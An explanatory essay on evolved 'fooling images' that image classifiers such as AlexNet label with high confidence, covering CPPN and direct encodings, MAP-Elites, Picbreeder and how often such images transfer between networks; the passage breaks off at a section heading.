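# Open-ended image evolution and the non-human visual features that neural networks share

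## The claim that networks agree on images people cannot recognise

An image classifier is a computer program that names what a picture shows. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary method, in which a computer varies pictures at random and keeps whatever scores best, to find pictures that a classifier would label with near certainty. People could not recognise many of the resulting pictures, and Nguyen and colleagues called these fooling images. One consists of alternating yellow and black bars. The classifier labelled it a school bus, with more than 99 percent certainty according to Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015).

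In an interview with the magazine Nautilus the following year, Jeff Clune claimed that these odd classifications of school buses were not limited to one network. "These neural networks all kind of agree what a school bus looks like," he said, adding that they accept as school buses many things no person would call one.

Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) also describes a small test by Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI firm Vicarious. After reading the paper, George pointed Spotter, an object-recognition app on his iPhone, at another of the evolved pictures, a pattern of wavy blue and orange lines that Clune's network had labelled a starfish with at least 99.6% confidence. The app also called it a starfish. George's shot differed from the original in lighting and angle and included some of the surrounding paper, so the answer did not depend on one exact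 arrangement of pixels. He thought this made the finding "pretty robust".

How much the remark and the test amount to depends on what "agree" means here, and that takes some vocabulary.

### What a classifier computes

The program receives a picture as a grid of numbers. Nguyen and colleagues mostly worked with AlexNet, a widely known design from 2012. Its input is a square of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values for each, or about 155,000 numbers. These pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values that reach it by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The last layer has one unit for every label on a fixed list.

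A final step turns the raw scores of that last layer into confidences. For C labels with raw scores z₁ to z_C, the confidence in label c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all the labels. Each confidence lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. The label with the highest confidence is the top-1 label.

Confidence is a share of a fixed total, so it measures how strongly a classifier favours one label over the others on its list. The list usually has no entry for "none of these", so a classifier can indicate uncertainty only by spreading its confidence over many labels. AlexNet often does this with real photographs. Across 50,000 test photographs, Nguyen and colleagues found a median top confidence of 60.3%, with a median of 86.7% when the label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. The yellow and black bars therefore scored higher than the median for correctly labelled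 photographs.

Training sets the weights without anyone writing down what a school bus is. The weights start out random. The training program feeds in photographs that people have already labelled, compares the network's confidences with the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. One network that Nguyen and colleagues trained themselves went through 450,000 of these steps, with 256 photographs in each, over about ten days on a single graphics processor.

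The photographs came from ImageNet, a labelled collection whose standard version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Far more of the classes are breeds of dog and cat than types of car. AlexNet's top-1 label was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, a respectable error rate for its generation.

A network uses features to turn pixels into confidences. A feature is a property of an image that some part of the network responds to and that the network can use to choose a label. It might be a colour, a texture, a repeated stripe or something people have no word for, and it need not be an object. Training rewards the use of any features that separate school buses from the other 999 classes, and evolution has to produce only those features. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the starfish picture has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and that the picture labelled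 a baseball has red stitching on white.

"Some part of a network" can mean a single unit or a combination of many. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched a set of photographs for those that most strongly activated a single unit of AlexNet, and then for those that most strongly activated a random weighted mixture of units. If φ(x) is the list of activations that an image x produces in a layer, the first search maximises one entry of φ(x), and the second maximises the product φ(x)·v for a random direction v. The photographs found for a random mixture had about as much in common with one another as those found for a single unit. A feature is therefore better understood as a direction across many units, and comparing two networks unit by unit may miss a feature that they share.

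### What "separately trained" can mean

Nguyen and colleagues tested evolved images on two kinds of network pairs. In the first, both networks had the same architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of their layers, and the same training photographs, but started from different random weights. In the second, the networks had different architectures. For this comparison they used AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a later and more accurate design.

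A stricter test is to train the networks on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 images and trained networks from scratch on each. A relatively large share of the images that misled one network also misled another trained on the other half. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added that models misled by the same image often give it the same wrong label. Nautilus quotes a sentence from that paper in support of Clune's claim.

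These last results concern adversarial examples, which are real images with small changes designed to cause an error. Adversarial examples are related to the fooling images, so the results make Clune's claim more plausible, but they are not evidence about the yellow and black bars. Two halves of one collection are also not completely independent, because the same people chose the labels and both halves were prepared the same way.

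The network on George's phone was fairly closely related to the one it agreed with. The startup Jetpac made Spotter. In *How to add a brain to your smart phone*, Jetpac's Pete Warden (2014) released the company's own technical framework to other developers. It implements "the full Krizhevsky stack" of 60 million connections, and AlexNet is Alex Krizhevsky's design. When a reader asked about Spotter in the comments under another post, *How to get computer vision out of the unimpressive valley*, Warden (2014) pointed to the code for the same framework. According to the documentation in Jetpac's *Added new network files from libCCV*, the training material was 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the app's store listing, quoted in Gadgets 360's *Google buys iPhone apps developer Jetpac*, mentions a million photos.

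The phone, then, very probably ran a network of roughly the same design, which Jetpac had trained separately on similar data. The test still suggests that the starfish label can survive a new training run and a crooked photo. It provides little evidence about networks that differ more deeply, and Nautilus reports only one picture, with no count of any that the app labelled differently.

### Three questions in one remark

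"All kind of agree" could mean three things, each of which needs a different test. It could mean that networks give the same answers or that they use the same internal features. Read with the part about what no person would say, it could also mean that they perceive something people do not.

The simplest way to test whether two networks agree is to show them the same image and check whether their top-1 labels match. An image made for one network transfers if another network, not used in making it, gives it the same label. In their survey of ways to compare networks, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call similarity between outputs functional similarity. It is easy to measure because both networks use the same list of labels in the same order, so their outputs for a label such as "school bus" can be compared directly.

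Representational similarity, Klabunde and colleagues' term for similarity between networks' internal activations, has no such common key. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, and one network's activations may be a rotated version of another's, which preserves every distance between images but changes every individual unit. Researchers have to decide which of these differences to ignore before they can measure similarity. With suitable choices, they find a good deal of it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists evidence of similar representations across random starts, widths, architectures, training datasets and training objectives, but describes the extent of the match with biological vision as controversial.

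Matching answers do not show that two networks use the same features. Klabunde and colleagues explain that networks which give different answers must differ somewhere inside, even if only in the last layer, but networks which agree may still be quite different internally. Suppose that one network recognises school buses mainly by their yellow and another mainly by the contrast of dark bands on a light ground. Both would label the evolved bars a school bus, each because of a different feature.

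Networks can also agree on an image because they share a default label. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 93.4% of the noise images with more than 50% confidence, and 49.7% of those labels were "frog". None were "airplane" or "ship". Two classifiers with this same bias but otherwise independent labels would agree on "frog" for about a quarter of such images (0.497 × 0.497 ≈ 0.25), which would not be evidence of a shared concept of frogs.

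Default labels are a weaker explanation for agreement on the evolved pictures, because the search targeted each of 1,000 labels and defaults can account for only a few of them. If a picture evolved to make one network label it a starfish gets the same label from another, it is reasonable to guess that the networks share a feature. Confirming this would require looking inside both networks, or changing the picture piece by piece and finding that both respond to the same change.

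"Unrecognisable" can mean that people cannot name an image unprompted, or that they cannot see the resemblance even after hearing the label. Few people would call the yellow and black bars a school bus unprompted, but most can see where the label came from once they hear it. Nguyen and colleagues say the same about many of their patterned pictures. People know that American school buses are yellow and black, but they would also expect to see wheels and windows. The network uses the same familiar feature, but it oddly needs little else to apply the label.

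Other evolved images look like static on an old television, and the network labelled some of them cheetahs or peacocks with at least 99% confidence. Knowing the label usually helps people much less with these images. Slate, following Clune, suggests that the cues may be very fine-grained, perhaps a certain run of green and purple pixels common in photographs of peacocks. This is speculation, but if it is right, the network uses cues that people do not use and would struggle to see even with help.

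### Four cases

A feature may be shared by several networks or private to one, and people may or may not recognise it. That leaves four possibilities.

| | People recognise the feature | People do not recognise the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Several networks use it** | A common visual cue, such as yellow and black bands for a school bus | An alien visual concept in the strict sense |
| **One network uses it** | A cue that people can name but other networks ignore | A quirk of one training run |

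A visual feature is alien in an interesting sense only if several networks share it and people cannot recognise it. "Alien" suggests a different way of seeing that several observers have in common. If people recognise the feature, the networks have arrived at something people already had. A feature that only one network uses may be an accident of that network's starting weights or training, with no bearing on how machines in general see.

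The famous example is a poor one by this standard. The bars probably belong among the common visual cues, assuming that the networks that accept them are responding to the same thing. The static images look the most foreign and are better candidates for the unrecognisable category, but Nguyen and colleagues ran their cross-network tests on the patterned pictures, so their paper offers no evidence that networks share a response to static.

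More recent work suggests that vision models have many features people cannot recognise, but that the models mostly do not seem to share them. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the internal representations of 162 vision models into simpler dimensions, measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, and asked people what the images that scored highest on it had in common. People could find no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. An alien concept in the strict sense would have to be in that 4%, at least if it shows up in ordinary photographs of objects, which the study used. Evolved pictures are very different from such photographs, so a study like this could easily miss a feature that matters for them.

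## How images are evolved to please a classifier

Before researchers used classifiers to select images for evolution, people made the selections themselves. On Picbreeder, a website that the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley and his students at the University of Central Florida opened in 2007, a visitor selected the pictures they liked from a set of 15. The program combined and randomly altered these to make 15 new pictures, and the visitor selected again. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, recommend this method for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. A person can easily tell whether a picture is appealing, but a conventional evolutionary algorithm needs a score, called fitness.

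People breeding pictures alone get tired and usually stop after 10 to 20 generations, often before anything notable has appeared. Picbreeder addressed this problem by letting visitors continue from pictures that others had published. The average published picture had about 151 generations behind it, of which its last breeder contributed about 20. Of the 763 top-rated pictures that Secretan and colleagues examined, only about 2% had a history of 20 generations or fewer. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley reported almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users by 2014. But in the first three years, the ten most productive users published more than half of the top-rated pictures.

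Researchers had been trying to automate the selection of images since at least the 1990s. In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images* (1994), Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem trained neural networks to predict one user's preferences and then let the networks guide evolution. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, cites a 2012 project by Machado, Correia and Romero that paired evolution with a classifier. *Breaking the Mould* (2020) describes a later system in which networks learn to tell the system's own pictures from those of famous artists, and evolution uses their output to move away from the system's earlier style.

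These models had learned from one user's choices or from a collection of art. By 2014, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a much broader set of images, was available for free. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used it instead of Picbreeder's visitors to choose which images to evolve further.

### Stepping stones and novelty

Experience with Picbreeder suggested that evolving images toward a single label, the obvious way to use a classifier, might work badly. This approach picks a label, such as "school bus", and keeps whatever raises the classifier's confidence in it.

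Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* recounts how Stanley began breeding images from one that resembled an alien's face. Over a few generations the round eyes happened to move down until they looked like wheels, so he carried on and ended up with a sports car. He doubted he would have got there if he had set out to breed a car. When he traced the ancestry of other striking pictures, he found that nearly all descended from pictures that looked completely different. Researchers call such intermediate forms stepping stones.

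Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this idea by making six pictures that people had already bred on Picbreeder the targets of automatic searches. The searches used the same software and the same way of representing pictures, so every target was reachable. They failed to find the more complex pictures, and matched the simpler ones only with much larger and messier descriptions than the originals. People had bred one famous Picbreeder image, a skull, in only 74 generations, by way of pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A search that rewards resemblance to a skull would give the dish no advantage.

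The experiment gave the search a fixed target and also replaced human judgment with a numerical measure of resemblance, so some of the failure may be due to a crude measure rather than to having a target. Either way, the failure is a good reason to be wary of aiming at one label at a time.

Novelty search goes to the opposite extreme and drops the target altogether. It rewards a candidate for being unlike what the search has already found. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) defines the novelty of a candidate x as its average distance from its k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μ_k:

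novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

In one test, Stanley and his student Joel Lehman evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. They scored each controller by where its robot ended up, giving higher scores for reaching parts of the maze that few others had reached. According to Quanta Magazine, this method produced a robot that found the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting robots for how close they came to the exit worked in only 3 of 40, because the direct route led into dead ends.

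A maze has a limited number of places to end up. Pictures are much harder to search because they can differ in far more ways, and most of the differences are uninteresting. Suppose the search measures distance pixel by pixel. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each contains 196,608 numbers. In pure static, where every number is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected squared difference per number between two pictures is 1/6, and the average for any pair will almost always be within one percent of that. Each new screen of static is therefore about as far from all the previous ones as they are from each other. The search could keep rewarding new static indefinitely, while two photographs of different churches under the same sky might count as near duplicates.

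Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune proposed the Innovation Engine to deal with this. As Lehman and colleagues describe it, it combines an evolutionary algorithm that collects a wide variety of candidates with a deep neural network that recognizes new kinds of candidate and judges their quality. Differences between images then count only if they change the network's response. For example, the search treats two images of static that get the same response as equivalent, but distinguishes a church from a mosque.

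The full proposal is an open-ended search, one that keeps producing new kinds of things and has no final target. The three researchers built a more modest version, which uses an already trained classifier and treats each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels as one kind of picture worth having. The same combination of classifier and evolution produced the fooling images.

### Two ways to write down a picture

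Evolution alters a genome, a description from which a program can draw the picture. The kind of description strongly affects what evolves, and Nguyen and colleagues tried two.

In the direct encoding, the genome is a list of 196,608 numbers, which give the hue, saturation and brightness of each pixel. The numbers start out random, so the first pictures look like static. To produce an offspring, the program copies the list and gives each number a separate 10% chance of changing, which at first alters nearly 20,000 of them. The rate halves every 1,000 generations, so the changes become finer as the search goes on.

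Nothing in the genome connects a pixel with its neighbour, so it is very difficult to produce anything regular. Suppose it would help to turn one dark band, 16 rows deep, yellow. The program would have to brighten 4,096 pixels, and each would need its own lucky change.

The second encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. This is a small network that takes the position of a pixel as its input and gives the colour of that pixel as its output. Drawing a picture takes a few steps:

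1. The program feeds the coordinates x and y of one pixel into the network.
2. Each node forms a weighted sum of its inputs, as a classifier's units do, and applies a simple function to it. The function may be a sine, a bell-shaped Gaussian, an S-shaped sigmoid or a straight line.
3. Three output nodes give the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.
4. The program repeats this for every pixel, using the same network each time.

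The genome is now the network, and mutation changes its weights, connections and functions. Picbreeder used the same kind of network, with each pixel's distance from the centre of the picture as an extra input.

A very small CPPN is enough to draw something like the yellow and black bars that AlexNet labelled a school bus. Let y run from −1 at the bottom of the picture to 1 at the top. Fix the hue at yellow and the saturation at its maximum, and let a sine of y set the brightness:

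brightness = ½ + ½ sin(8πy)

At y = 1/16 the sine is 1, the brightness is 1, and the pixel is bright yellow. At y = 3/16 the sine is −1, the brightness is 0, and the pixel is black, whatever its hue. The pattern repeats every quarter of a unit, so the picture contains eight yellow bars and eight black ones. The bars are horizontal because the formula does not include x. Passing the sine through a steep sigmoid would sharpen their edges.

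The network that evolved for the published picture is probably less tidy, but this example shows how much a single mutation can change.

| Mutation | New brightness formula | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Change the weight on y | ½ + ½ sin(10πy) | Ten pairs of bars instead of eight |
| Connect x to the sine | ½ + ½ sin(8πy + 8πx) | Diagonal bars |
| Connect x through a Gaussian | ½ + ½ sin(8πy + 10 exp(−x²)) | Curved bars, with the left half mirroring the right |

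Each of these changes redraws most of the picture at once and leaves it regular. The direct encoding would need many thousands of coordinated changes to do the same.

CPPNs usually start with no nodes between input and output, and mutation adds nodes over time, so simple pictures tend to evolve before complicated ones. The CPPNs behind published Picbreeder images had an average of about 50 nodes and 147 connections, which is still a much shorter description than a list of 196,608 pixel values.

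The encoding produces structured images, but not necessarily recognisable ones. When Secretan and colleagues bred CPPNs by random selection instead of human selection, the pictures had visible shapes and symmetries but resembled nothing familiar. People using the same kind of network bred recognisable faces, animals and landscapes. When Nguyen and colleagues showed some Picbreeder images to an ImageNet classifier, its top label was often related to the name the human breeder had chosen. CPPNs can therefore draw things that both people and classifiers recognise, which is what the researchers had hoped evolution would find. If evolution found something else, the encoding alone would not explain it.

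### A thousand contests at once

An algorithm called MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites", decides which pictures survive. It keeps the best picture found so far for each of many goals and breeds new pictures from all of them.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the original version, in which the user chooses some properties of interest and divides their range into cells. To design robots, for instance, one might keep the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. Each robot has one height and one weight, so it competes in only one cell.

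Nguyen and colleagues changed this for pictures. They set up one niche for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and every new picture competes in all of them. In outline:

```
for each label c:
    best[c] = 0

create some random pictures and enter each one in the contest below

repeat:
    parent = a randomly chosen champion
    child  = a mutated copy of parent
    p      = the classifier's confidences for child
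    for each label c:
        if p[c] > best[c]:
            champion[c] = child
            best[c]     = p[c]
```

The ImageNet confidences for each picture were averaged over ten crops, some of them mirrored, so a picture could not score well if it got high confidence in only one exact position.

Here is one round with invented numbers. The program randomly picks the champion for "window shade", a picture of pale horizontal slats. A mutation shifts the hue to yellow and darkens the gaps. The classifier gives the resulting child the following confidences.

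| Label | Champion's confidence | Child's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window shade | 0.58 | 0.20 | The old champion stays |
| School bus | 0.31 | 0.46 | The child takes over |
| Taxi | 0.12 | 0.22 | The child takes over |
| All 997 others | various | 0.12 in total | No change |

The child now holds two niches, and the parent keeps its own. A search for window shades alone would have discarded the child, because it scores much lower than its parent as a window shade, and a search for school buses alone might never have bred from an image of slats.

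Later rounds can mutate the child as either a school bus or a taxi. One mutation might thicken the black bars and raise the school bus score, and another might break them up into a chequered strip that raises the taxi score. The two lines of descent must eventually separate, because confidences sum to 1 and no picture can have more than 50% for both labels.

MAP-Elites gets its stepping stones by keeping each picture that is the best so far at something and making it available for every other goal. Mouret and Clune call the move from one goal to another "goal switching". On Picbreeder, pictures survived because someone found them interesting. One was an alien's face, which was still available when it began to look like a car.

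There is some evidence that goal switching helps. Mouret and Clune report that, in a 2015 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, MAP-Elites found better candidates than a separate search for each niche. The fooling-images paper, however, describes MAP-Elites as more computationally efficient but reports, without showing the data, that using it instead of single-target evolution did not affect the results. The two reports are compatible if "results" means that both methods produce unrecognisable pictures that the classifier labels with confidence. In that case, goal switching improves the scores and saves computing time but is not needed to fool the classifier.

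### What evolved

Nguyen and colleagues began with handwritten digits, using LeNet, a small classifier trained on the MNIST collection. With the direct encoding, every run took at most 50 generations to produce images for all ten digits that LeNet labelled with at least 99.99% confidence, though the images looked like static. CPPNs reached the same confidence after a few generations, and their images had more strokes and shapes but still no recognisable digits. Across 50 separate runs, images for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and images for "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Evolution apparently reproduced parts of the digits that the network used to tell them apart and left out the rest.

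The researchers suspected that MNIST made this too easy, because a network trained on its 60,000 images might have overfit, learning peculiarities of those images that do not hold more generally. They therefore repeated the experiment with AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs.

The direct encoding did much worse there. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 21.59%. The encoding still reached 99% or more for 45 labels, and these are the static-like images with labels such as "cheetah". CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

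The direct encoding's extra generations helped it somewhat less than their number suggests. If its mutation rate halved every 1,000 generations without a lower limit, offspring would have had fewer than one changed number on average from generation 15,000 onwards, so the last quarter of the run could have achieved very little. A different schedule might have narrowed the gap but is unlikely to have closed it, because even a simple pattern requires many separate changes.

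The CPPN median is slightly above the 86.7% for correctly classified photographs. The two groups are not alike, because each champion is the best of a very large number of attempts to raise one particular score, while nobody had selected the photographs for their scores. The result shows that confidence cannot separate evolved pictures from real ones, but not that AlexNet would give high confidence to an arbitrary pattern. The low median for the direct encoding suggests that it takes some searching to find an image that AlexNet labels with confidence.

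#### Variety and family resemblance

The CPPN pictures also differ greatly from label to label, and include grids, stripes, rings and blobs. Adversarial examples show that a tiny change can be enough to alter a label, so evolution could instead have made 1,000 nearly identical copies of one pattern, each with its own invisible adjustment. Nguyen and colleagues took the variety as a sign that evolution was producing features specific to each class.

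Some pictures look alike, usually because they evolved for similar classes. In one run, a single type of picture scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another type for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. This is expected with MAP-Elites, because a picture that raises the classifier's confidence for one lizard is likely to do reasonably well for another. It then takes over that niche too, and its descendants look similar.

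A different run produced a different type of picture for the same lizards. Evolution therefore found only some of the features that would have worked for a label, and which ones it found depended on chance. This complicates any argument from a single evolved image. For example, AlexNet labels the yellow and black bars "school bus", but it may give the same label to many images that look nothing like them.

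#### The trouble with dogs and cats

CPPNs did poorly on a block of about 130 labels for dog breeds and various cats. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, and both could be true.

One possible explanation is that AlexNet was trained on more images of these animals, because so many ImageNet classes are breeds, and probably uses more of its units to represent them. It may therefore be less overfit on them and harder to fool.

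The other is a matter of arithmetic. To get a high confidence for "Japanese spaniel", a picture must have a high raw score for that breed and much lower scores for all the similar ones. Suppose that it leads each of k rival breeds by a margin g and that all other labels are negligible. Its confidence is then

1 / (1 + k × exp(−g))

To reach 99% confidence with k close rivals, the margin g has to equal the natural logarithm of 99k, which is about 4.6 for one rival and 9.2 for 100. A feature that means "small fluffy dog" raises the scores of the target class and all its rivals together, so it doesn't increase the margin.

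Lehman and colleagues had the same difficulty with specific breeds when they evolved three-dimensional objects. They added broader niches, such as one for dogs in general, whose score is the sum of the confidences for all the breeds it covers. Such a niche could help distinguish between the two explanations. If competition between breeds is the main obstacle, the general dog niche should be easy to fill because the breeds' confidences are added together, but it should still be difficult if the network is harder to fool about dogs.

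#### How much of the strangeness comes from the method

Many of the CPPN pictures repeat one motif. Sine functions naturally produce repetition, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements by hand to check whether they made any difference to the classifier. The classifier's confidence fell for many pictures, though usually only a little, so the repetition was not just a by-product of the encoding. Real objects seldom repeat like this. A remote control has a limited number of buttons, and a network that relied on a remote control's overall shape ought to give a lower score to an endless grid of buttons.

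The researchers also made pictures without evolution, by gradient ascent. This method calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's confidence in a label, adjusts all the pixels to raise that confidence, and repeats. Unlike evolution, which needs only the final scores, gradient ascent requires access to the network's inner workings. It also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that reached 99.99% confidence, but they looked different from the evolved static and patterns. When the researchers added constraints that favoured smoother pictures, the results became easier to recognise and the confidence dropped slightly.

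Different search methods produced at least three very different styles of picture that the same kind of classifier accepted. The look of a fooling image depends a lot on the method that produced it, so its strangeness is weak evidence that the classifier uses strange features. Neither evolutionary search rewarded images for being recognisable to people.

Some pictures were still recognisable, at least to someone who knew the label, including a bagel, a strawberry and a ski mask. The researchers entered a selection in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, where 35.5% of submissions were accepted. The jury accepted their entry and gave it an award. That counts as a success for an Innovation Engine, whose purpose is to produce interesting things, even though the same pictures count against AlexNet as a classifier.

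### Why the search is only partly open-ended

Like Picbreeder, the algorithm has no single target and often reaches a goal by a route that nobody planned. But its 1,000 goals are fixed before it starts. A picture of something not on the list, however interesting to a person, survives only if it happens to raise the classifier's confidence in one of the listed classes.

The search can also run out of goals, because confidence cannot exceed 100% and a champion close to that figure leaves almost nothing to reward in its niche. This happened quickly with the ten MNIST digits, where the median confidence was 99.99% by generation 200. A thousand labels last longer, but the search will still stall if its champions get close to 100% on all of them.

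Lehman and colleagues describe the limitation using Margaret Boden's distinction between exploratory creativity, which finds new things within a given space of possibilities, and transformational creativity, which changes the space itself. They class the current Innovation Engine as exploratory. It can draw an enormous range of pictures, but its criteria for an interesting picture never change, because the classifier's training fixed them in advance. Stanley, by contrast, could change his goal from an alien to a car halfway through breeding an image.

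Other systems revise their own standards. Lehman and colleagues point to DeLeNoX, which repeatedly retrains a neural network without labels and uses it to redefine what counts as different. Quanta Magazine describes POET, a system that Stanley, Clune and others built at Uber, which evolves obstacle courses alongside the simulated robots that must cross them. The new courses keep giving the robots new problems, whereas AlexNet scores evolved pictures against the same 1,000 labels in every generation.

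## Whether an image evolved for one network convinces another

The fooling images described so far had to fool only one classifier. Researchers can check in two ways whether another classifier responds to the same thing, and the results may differ.

A transfer test gives a finished image to a network that wasn't used to evolve it and checks whether the top-1 label stays the same. A convergence test repeats the search from a new random start, or with a different network scoring the images, and compares the resulting images.

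An image can transfer from one network to another even if separate searches with the two networks would produce different images. For example, a search with one network might produce yellow and black bars for "school bus". A second network might accept the bars too, even though a search with that network would have produced rows of dark windows on yellow. Searches can also converge on similar images for reasons that have little to do with the classifiers. The patterned images come from CPPNs, for instance, which draw bars very easily.

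### The 2014 transfer test

The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* describes how Nguyen and colleagues tested whether CPPN images fool networks other than the one they were evolved for. They used two ImageNet networks, A and B, with the same architecture and training but different random starting weights. They evolved 1,000 images with each network, then showed A's images to B and B's to A. They did the same with two digit classifiers, using 300 images from each. In a harder test, they exchanged 1,000 images in each direction between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures but were trained on the same photographs.

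| Images evolved with | Shown to | Same top-1 label | Same label, at least 99% from both | Matches scoring higher on the original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network B | ImageNet network A | 62.8% | 5.0% | 95.1% |
| ImageNet network A | ImageNet network B | 65.9% | 7.2% | 98.0% |
| **ImageNet average** | | **64.4%** | **6.1%** | **96.6%** |
| Digit network B | Digit network A | 43.3% | 27.3% | 88.5% |
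| Digit network A | Digit network B | 48.7% | 27.3% | 95.9% |
| **Digit average** | | **46.0%** | **27.3%** | **92.2%** |
| GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 20.7% | no figure | no figure |
| AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 17.3% | no figure | no figure |

Almost two thirds of the ImageNet images kept their label when only the starting weights changed, but very few also kept a high confidence. The 99% column gives shares of all the images, not just of the matches, since 82 of 300 digit images is 27.3% and no whole number out of the 130 or 146 matches gives that percentage. Among the matches alone, both networks had at least 99% confidence for about 60% of the digit images but about 9% of the ImageNet images.

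Part of this difference existed before the images were tested on the second network. The digit images had a median confidence of 99.99% on their own network, so nearly all of them could have met the 99% threshold. In the main ImageNet experiment, the median was 88.11%. If the images in the transfer test were similar, at least half of them had already scored below 99% on the network they were evolved for.

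The paper is inconsistent about the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues write that many images received at least 99.99% confidence from both networks, but the table they cite counts images with at least 99%. The 6.1% and 27.3% figures use the 99% threshold. Some images may well have met the stricter one, but the paper gives no figures for it.

The last column shows how much the images depend on the network used to evolve them. The original network gave the higher score for more than nine matches in ten. If the images scored equally well on both networks, each would give the higher score about half the time. Evolution keeps any mutation that raises the original network's score, whether through a feature both networks respond to or a peculiarity of the original, so a finished image will usually contain some of each.

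The experiment uses many images but only one pair of networks for each comparison. Champions for similar labels often share ancestors and look alike, so the images are not independent. The gaps between the two directions, such as 20.7% against 17.3%, are therefore too small to be strong evidence of a real difference.

### Compared with chance and with photographs

With 1,000 labels, a network that answered at random would match 0.1% of the images. A network that favored a few default labels would hardly do better, because evolution breeds only one champion image for each label. The 64.4% rate is more than 600 times this level, and the 17.3% rate is 173 times.

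Chance is 10% for digits, so 46.0% is less than five times chance. The digit networks agreed less often than the ImageNet networks even though they had far fewer possible labels.

Networks that learned from the same labelled photographs can be expected to agree far more often than chance, so a better comparison is how often they agree on ordinary pictures. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a more accurate design, ResNet-v2-50, on ImageNet ten times with different random choices. On average, two of these networks gave different top-1 labels to 15.22% of test photographs, so they agreed on about 85%. They disagreed on 5.87% of the photographs that a network classified correctly and 44.77% of those it got wrong.

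The evolved images, at 64.4%, fall between these two groups. A fair comparison would use AlexNet, which is wrong about 42.6% of photographs, compared with 24% for ResNet-v2-50. If two AlexNets disagreed at the same rates on correctly and incorrectly classified photographs, they would agree on about

0.574 × 94.1% + 0.426 × 55.2% ≈ 78%

of photographs overall. This estimate is probably generous, because a less accurate network is likely to be less stable even where it is right. A retrained copy of a network therefore agrees with the original about evolved images somewhat less often than about photographs, but the difference may not be large.

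The difference is much clearer for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and showing it requires no estimate. Two classifiers give the same label whenever both are right, so the share of pictures on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove. AlexNet's error rate is 42.6% and GoogLeNet's is 31.3%, so they must agree on at least 26.1% of test photographs. Evolved images transferred between them less often than that.

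Their real agreement on photographs was almost certainly far higher than the minimum. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of photographs, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Two classifiers that are both wrong can still give different labels, so an average pair gave the same label to at most 85% of photographs. Combined with the classifiers' average accuracy of 75.6%, the 85% figure implies that an average pair was right together on about 68%, which is the lower limit on their agreement. Most of these classifiers are better than AlexNet, so a pair that includes it would probably agree less.

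Clune's remark that networks "all kind of agree" about school buses fits the retrained copies reasonably well. Across the two architectures, however, the other network labeled about four in five images differently. The remaining fifth is still far more than chance would produce.

### Images evolved for several networks at once

An evolved image may fail to convince a second network because no image of that kind would, or because evolution did not select for images that convince both. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues helps to separate these possibilities. They jointly evolved images for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a slight variation on AlexNet), scoring each image by the average of the three networks' confidences. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 labels had an image with an average confidence of at least 90%.

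If the three networks' average confidence in a label is at least 90%, each network's confidence must be at least 70%, because the other two can contribute no more than 100% each. Any confidence above 50% makes a label the top-1 label, so for at least 231 labels there is a synthetic image that all three networks classify under that label.

The median across all the labels was 65.2%, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as high. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because an image that got 100% from AlexNet and its near-copy CaffeNet but 0% from GoogLeNet would average 66.7%.

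Evolution used the scores of all three networks, so this was not a transfer test. It shows that images that score well on several architectures exist for many labels, and that a search can find them when it selects for them. A search that uses one network does not select for scores on the others, so it finds these images only when they happen to score well on that network too.

### Whether separate searches end in the same picture

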